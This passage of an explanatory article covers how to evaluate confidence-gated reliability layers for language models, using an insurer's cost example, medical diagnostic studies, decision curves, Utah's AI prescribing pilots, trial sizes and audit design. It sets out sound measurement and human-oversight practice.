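The test should then compare the layer with the bare model, a stronger model that costs the same as the layer, advisers working alone, and advisers reviewing every draft. If the insurer's confidence score requires ten drafts at 1p each, the fair comparison is with a larger model that costs 10p per question.

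Suppose the larger model gets 95% of questions right. As before, a wrong answer costs £100, a review costs £8 and catches 60% of wrong drafts, and advisers who work without drafts get 3% of questions wrong. Answering a question without a draft costs £15 in adviser time. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions.

| Arrangement | Wrong answers sent | Cost of errors | Adviser time | Model fees | Total |
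|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 100 | £10,000 | £0 | £10 | £10,010 |
| Larger model alone | 50 | £5,000 | £0 | £100 | £5,100 |
| Small model with the layer | About 50 | £4,960 | £1,600 | £100 | £6,660 |
| Advisers review every draft | 40 | £4,000 | £8,000 | £10 | £12,010 |
| Advisers alone | 30 | £3,000 | £15,000 | £0 | £18,000 |

The layer would have passed a test against only the small model, because adding the layer costs far less than using the small model alone. But the larger model sends about as many wrong answers as the layer and costs £1,560 less. The insurer could also put the layer around the larger model, but it would need to test that combination separately because the larger model's remaining errors may be harder to detect.

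### Running the comparison

The test questions should come from after the insurer fixed its settings. A random split of old questions puts cases from the same weeks in both halves, so it can't show how the layer will perform on next month's questions.

The insurer should report yield, selective risk, delay and cost for each arrangement. Averages can mislead, especially for delay. If 800 customers get an answer at once and 200 wait four hours for an adviser, the average wait is 48 minutes, although no customer waits 48 minutes.

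Each result also needs a confidence interval, which can be calculated with the bootstrap. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the test questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between two arrangements. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If some customers asked several questions, the program should draw customers instead and include all of each one's questions, because questions from the same customer are likely to share difficulties.

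The labels can also be wrong, particularly when a language model judges the answers. Airbnb's engineers check whether a difference between two systems persists when they change the judge. According to Airbnb's *From weeks to a day*, a difference that reverses with a new judge isn't worth acting on, even if it is statistically significant.

### Removing one component at a time

The insurer can measure what each part of the layer contributes by repeating the test without that part. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for a diagnostic agent that a hospital can run on its own computers. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. The researchers tried adding a second agent to criticize the list of possible diagnoses. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4%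 without it, and they left the critic out of the rest of the study.

Removal tests can also make a useful part look worthless. If the insurer's clause lookup and its entailment model catch the same ten errors, removing either one lets no more errors through, but removing both lets through all ten. The insurer should therefore test removing overlapping checks together as well as one at a time. It should also compare the versions at the same coverage.

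### Higher accuracy with a lower yield

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agent could handle some cases alone and leave the rest to clinicians. They ran the agent five times on each of 551 cases, which were built from real hospital records and covered seven diseases. The confidence score measured how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. If the score was at least 0.90, they kept the agent's diagnosis. Otherwise, the case went to a clinician.

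| | All cases | Accepted | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 499 | 269 | 230 |
| Wrong | 52 | 3 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 98.9% | 82.4% |

Accuracy among accepted cases rose from 90.6% to 98.9%, but yield fell from 90.6% to 48.8%, and the agent didn't diagnose any additional patient correctly. The gate would lead to more correct diagnoses only if clinicians got more than 230 of the 279 deferred cases right. They might do so easily, but the workflow was a simulation in which no clinician diagnosed those cases. The study shows that the score sorts cases well, but it doesn't show whether a hospital using it would diagnose more patients correctly.

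InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a benchmark of six reliability layers published in November 2026, found the same pattern. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and errors in the initial data extraction limited the whole pipeline's yield. InfoQ recommends tracking yield, replacing generated answers with deterministic lookups, and fixing the extraction before adding more checks.

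### Three kinds of confidence in the medical agent

Zhang and colleagues compared agreement between runs with two other confidence signals, the probability the model assigned to its own words and the language of the answer, such as how often it hedged. Agreement on the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the probability of the diagnosis. Hedging was most informative in the written reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.792.

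The difference was larger in a stress test, in which the researchers withheld the patient's initial history and let the simulated patient give unreliable answers. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement between runs also fell sharply. The other two signals changed much less, and for pneumonia both rose while accuracy fell. A hospital that relied on either of them would have had little warning that the agent was missing essential information.

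The 98.9% figure is uncertain because it is based on three errors in 272 cases, which gives a 95% interval for the error rate of about 0.2% to 3.2%. The labels add to the uncertainty. In a sample of 181 cases, the automated judge agreed with a panel of physicians 92.3% of the time, so its mistakes could outnumber the errors it was counting. Physicians also found that some of the agent's "errors" were reasonable diagnoses that the hospital's coding system could not record.

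Results were much worse on VivaBench, a harder set of published case reports. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.719, and the best accuracy among accepted cases was 89.9%, at 32.0% coverage. A hospital that expected about 1% of accepted diagnoses to be wrong could have found that about 10% were.

The five runs also used about five times as many tokens as one run. Zhang and colleagues found that a cloud model, GPT-5.2, reached 90.7% accuracy in the same agent, but they did not test a stronger model that cost the same as the five runs.

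### Net benefit and decision curves

AUROC doesn't depend on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Net benefit does:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / all cases

Here t is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. A doctor whose threshold for ordering close monitoring is 20% accepts four needless orders for each patient who needs one. Each false alarm therefore offsets 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 of a true alarm.

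*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to patients at a Turkish hospital who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Some of these patients later lose blood supply to part of the brain. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists each patient's records up to days 1, 3 and 5, and asked them to estimate the risk of this complication. Of the 201 patients with a clear outcome, 60 developed it.

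Suppose a simple warning flags 48 of those 60 patients and 59 of the other 141. The table compares its net benefit with that of monitoring everyone or no one.

| Threshold probability | Follow the warning | Monitor everyone | Monitor no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.206 | 0.221 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.043 | −0.169 | 0 |

A hospital that would act at a 10% risk should ignore this warning and monitor everyone. At a threshold of 20% or 40%, the warning is worth following. A decision curve plots these values across a range of thresholds. If a model gives probabilities instead of a yes-or-no warning, every patient whose probability reaches a given threshold counts as an alarm at that point on the curve.

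For the insurer, an alarm means sending a draft for review, and its earlier threshold of 0.87 corresponds to a 13% risk of error. At that threshold, the net benefit is 0.066 for reviewing the 200 lowest-scoring drafts and −0.038 for reviewing every draft. Reviewing only the 200 also has a lower total cost before model fees.

In the hospital study, using GPT-5.5's estimates to decide whom to monitor had a higher net benefit than monitoring everyone or no one, mainly at low and moderate thresholds. But the model's net benefit curves largely overlapped with the specialists', so it had no clear advantage over their judgment. The analysis was retrospective, and no doctor acted on the predictions.

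### Fewer false reassurances from a more cautious threshold

Ay and colleagues also counted false reassurances, meaning patients rated as low risk who went on to develop the complication. GPT-5.5 gave the fewest.

| | GPT-5.5 | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk ratings among patients with the complication | 3.3% to 11.7% | 11.7% to 23.3% |
| Low-risk ratings among patients without it | 30.5% | About 53% |
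| AUROC | 0.703 to 0.747 | 0.712 to 0.764 |

GPT-5.5 rated fewer patients as low risk than the specialists did, both among those in danger and among those who were not, and it ranked patients no better. Its better result in the first row therefore does not by itself show that it was better at recognizing patients in danger. The specialists could have reduced their false reassurances by using the low rating less often, but that would have led to more unnecessary scans and monitoring. A decision layer can seem to improve in the same way if its designer raises the threshold, so the insurer should compare layers at an equal number of reviews.

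GPT-5.5's stated confidence would have been a poor basis for deciding which predictions to accept. It averaged about 74% for right predictions and 73% for wrong ones, and roughly a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong.

A fair test has to let people and models answer in the same format. In this study, GPT-5.5 could give any percentage, while the specialists had to choose one of four ranges. When the researchers put GPT-5.5's day-1 estimates into the same ranges, its AUROC fell from 0.703 to 0.666, and they could no longer rule out that it was worse than the specialists by more than the permitted margin of 0.10.

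GPT-5.5's AUROC also rose as records accumulated, from 0.703 on day 1 to 0.747 by day 5. But 16 patients already had signs of the complication by day 5, so their records may have revealed the outcome. Among the other 185 patients, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.706 to 0.710. The same problem can arise when an insurer tests its layer on old claims, if the files contain notes that an adviser added after the decision.

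### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can suspend some of its rules for companies that test AI under an agreed safety plan. In January 2026, it let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. The company plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase and random samples in the third.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When a physician disagreed, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

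These rates measure agreement, not accuracy. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, the sample was small, and a physician who sees a recommendation may be swayed by it. The 97% figure is also biased upward, because a second physician examined only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, so the second review could only increase agreement. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician, without revealing the first decision.

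The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board, says reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. The state has since started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. An update on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, about three months into the pilot, said neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also said there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most outcome measures belong to later phases.

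Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician authorized every request. The published results cover only that phase and include no comparison with ordinary renewals. They can't show whether renewals would be safe without the physician's review or whether the system saves physicians time. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that members of the licensing board, who learned of the program from the news, had asked the state to halt it.

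In October 2026, Utah approved another pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and lets the company share de-identified data with state-vetted auditors. The pilot has no published outcomes yet.

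Reaching the 100th patient would not show that the system is safe enough for lighter review. If physicians found no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3.0%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, it could be as high as 0.6%. Both figures assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

### How few trials there are

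Nobody appears to have published a randomized or before-and-after trial of a confidence-gated language-model system in routine use. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory studies of confidence displays, simulations such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, and pilots without a comparison group.

Evidence from real use is scarce even for language models in general. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies from January 2019 to April 2026. Only nine involved real clinical use, six were controlled trials, and nine described any monitoring after deployment.

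One obstacle is the number of cases a trial needs. Suppose the insurer randomly assigns each new question either to the layer or to one of the other arrangements in the cost table. If it compares the layer with the small model alone, it needs about 430 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrong answers from 10% to 5%. If it compares the layer with advisers who review every draft, the error rates are 5% for the layer and 4% for the advisers, and each group needs about 6,700 questions. At 1,000 questions a month, that second trial would take more than a year, and someone would have to label every answer.

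A before-and-after comparison is easier to organize but harder to interpret. If the insurer introduces the layer in spring, wrong answers may fall simply because fewer customers ask about burst pipes. Introducing it to one team of advisers at a time, in random order, would better separate the layer's effect from the season's, because some teams would still be using the old process in the same months.

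### Auditing the accepted answers

Once the layer is in use, advisers see only the answers it withholds, so they could not tell from their work if the error rate among accepted answers doubled.

The insurer therefore needs to audit a random sample of accepted answers. The auditor should answer each question before seeing what the customer received, to avoid being swayed by it.

Small audits reliably detect only large increases in the error rate. Suppose the insurer audits 100 accepted answers a month, at £8 each, and investigates if it finds six or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 2%, false alarms will occur in fewer than 2% of months. But if the rate doubles to 4%, the audit has only a 21% chance of triggering an investigation in any one month. With 400 audits and an alarm at 15 errors, the chance rises to about 64%, but the audits then cost £3,200 a month, twice as much as reviewing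 the withheld drafts. The insurer should include the cost of audits when comparing the layer with alternatives.

Errors are rarely spread evenly, so the insurer can learn more from the same number of audits by checking known weak points more often. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a study of how to measure very rare failures, reports that language models fail in strongly systematic patterns. Among the insurer's 800 accepted answers, only 20 concern empty houses, but they contain six of the 16 errors. A random sample of 100 would include two or three of them. Auditing all 20 costs £160 and finds all six errors. To estimate the overall error rate, the insurer has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of accepted answers. Otherwise, the extra audits will make the layer look worse than it is.

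### Drift alarms and recalibration

Audits are slow, so the insurer also needs signals it can compute every day without labels, such as coverage, the distribution of scores, the share of drafts that fail each check and the mix of topics. A sudden change is a reason to audit more answers, but accuracy can fall even when these signals are steady. In the medical stress test, the model's own probabilities barely changed as accuracy fell by 20 points.

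A company that rents its model may not know when the provider changes it. Ay and colleagues could record only the name "GPT-5.5 Thinking", because the web interface showed no stable version number. The insurer can detect some changes by sending its system the same few hundred labeled questions every day and comparing the answers and scores with earlier results. It must keep these questions out of any data used to tune the layer.

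After any change to the model or a smaller part of the system, the insurer should refit its probabilities and choose the threshold again. Zhang and colleagues kept the diagnostic model the same but changed the program that compares the meanings of its answers. At a threshold of 0.85, coverage was 62.6% with one program and 73.9% with another, but accuracy was no better with the second. The number of runs also affected the results. At a threshold of 0.90, the agent's errors among accepted cases fell from seven with three runs to three with five runs and one with ten.

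The safest way to introduce a new version is to run it alongside the old one without sending its answers to customers. Advisers label a random sample of its drafts, including those it would have accepted, and the insurer uses the labels to set and test a new threshold. The old version stays in use until that testing is done. If the provider has already withdrawn it, every answer goes to an adviser in the meantime.
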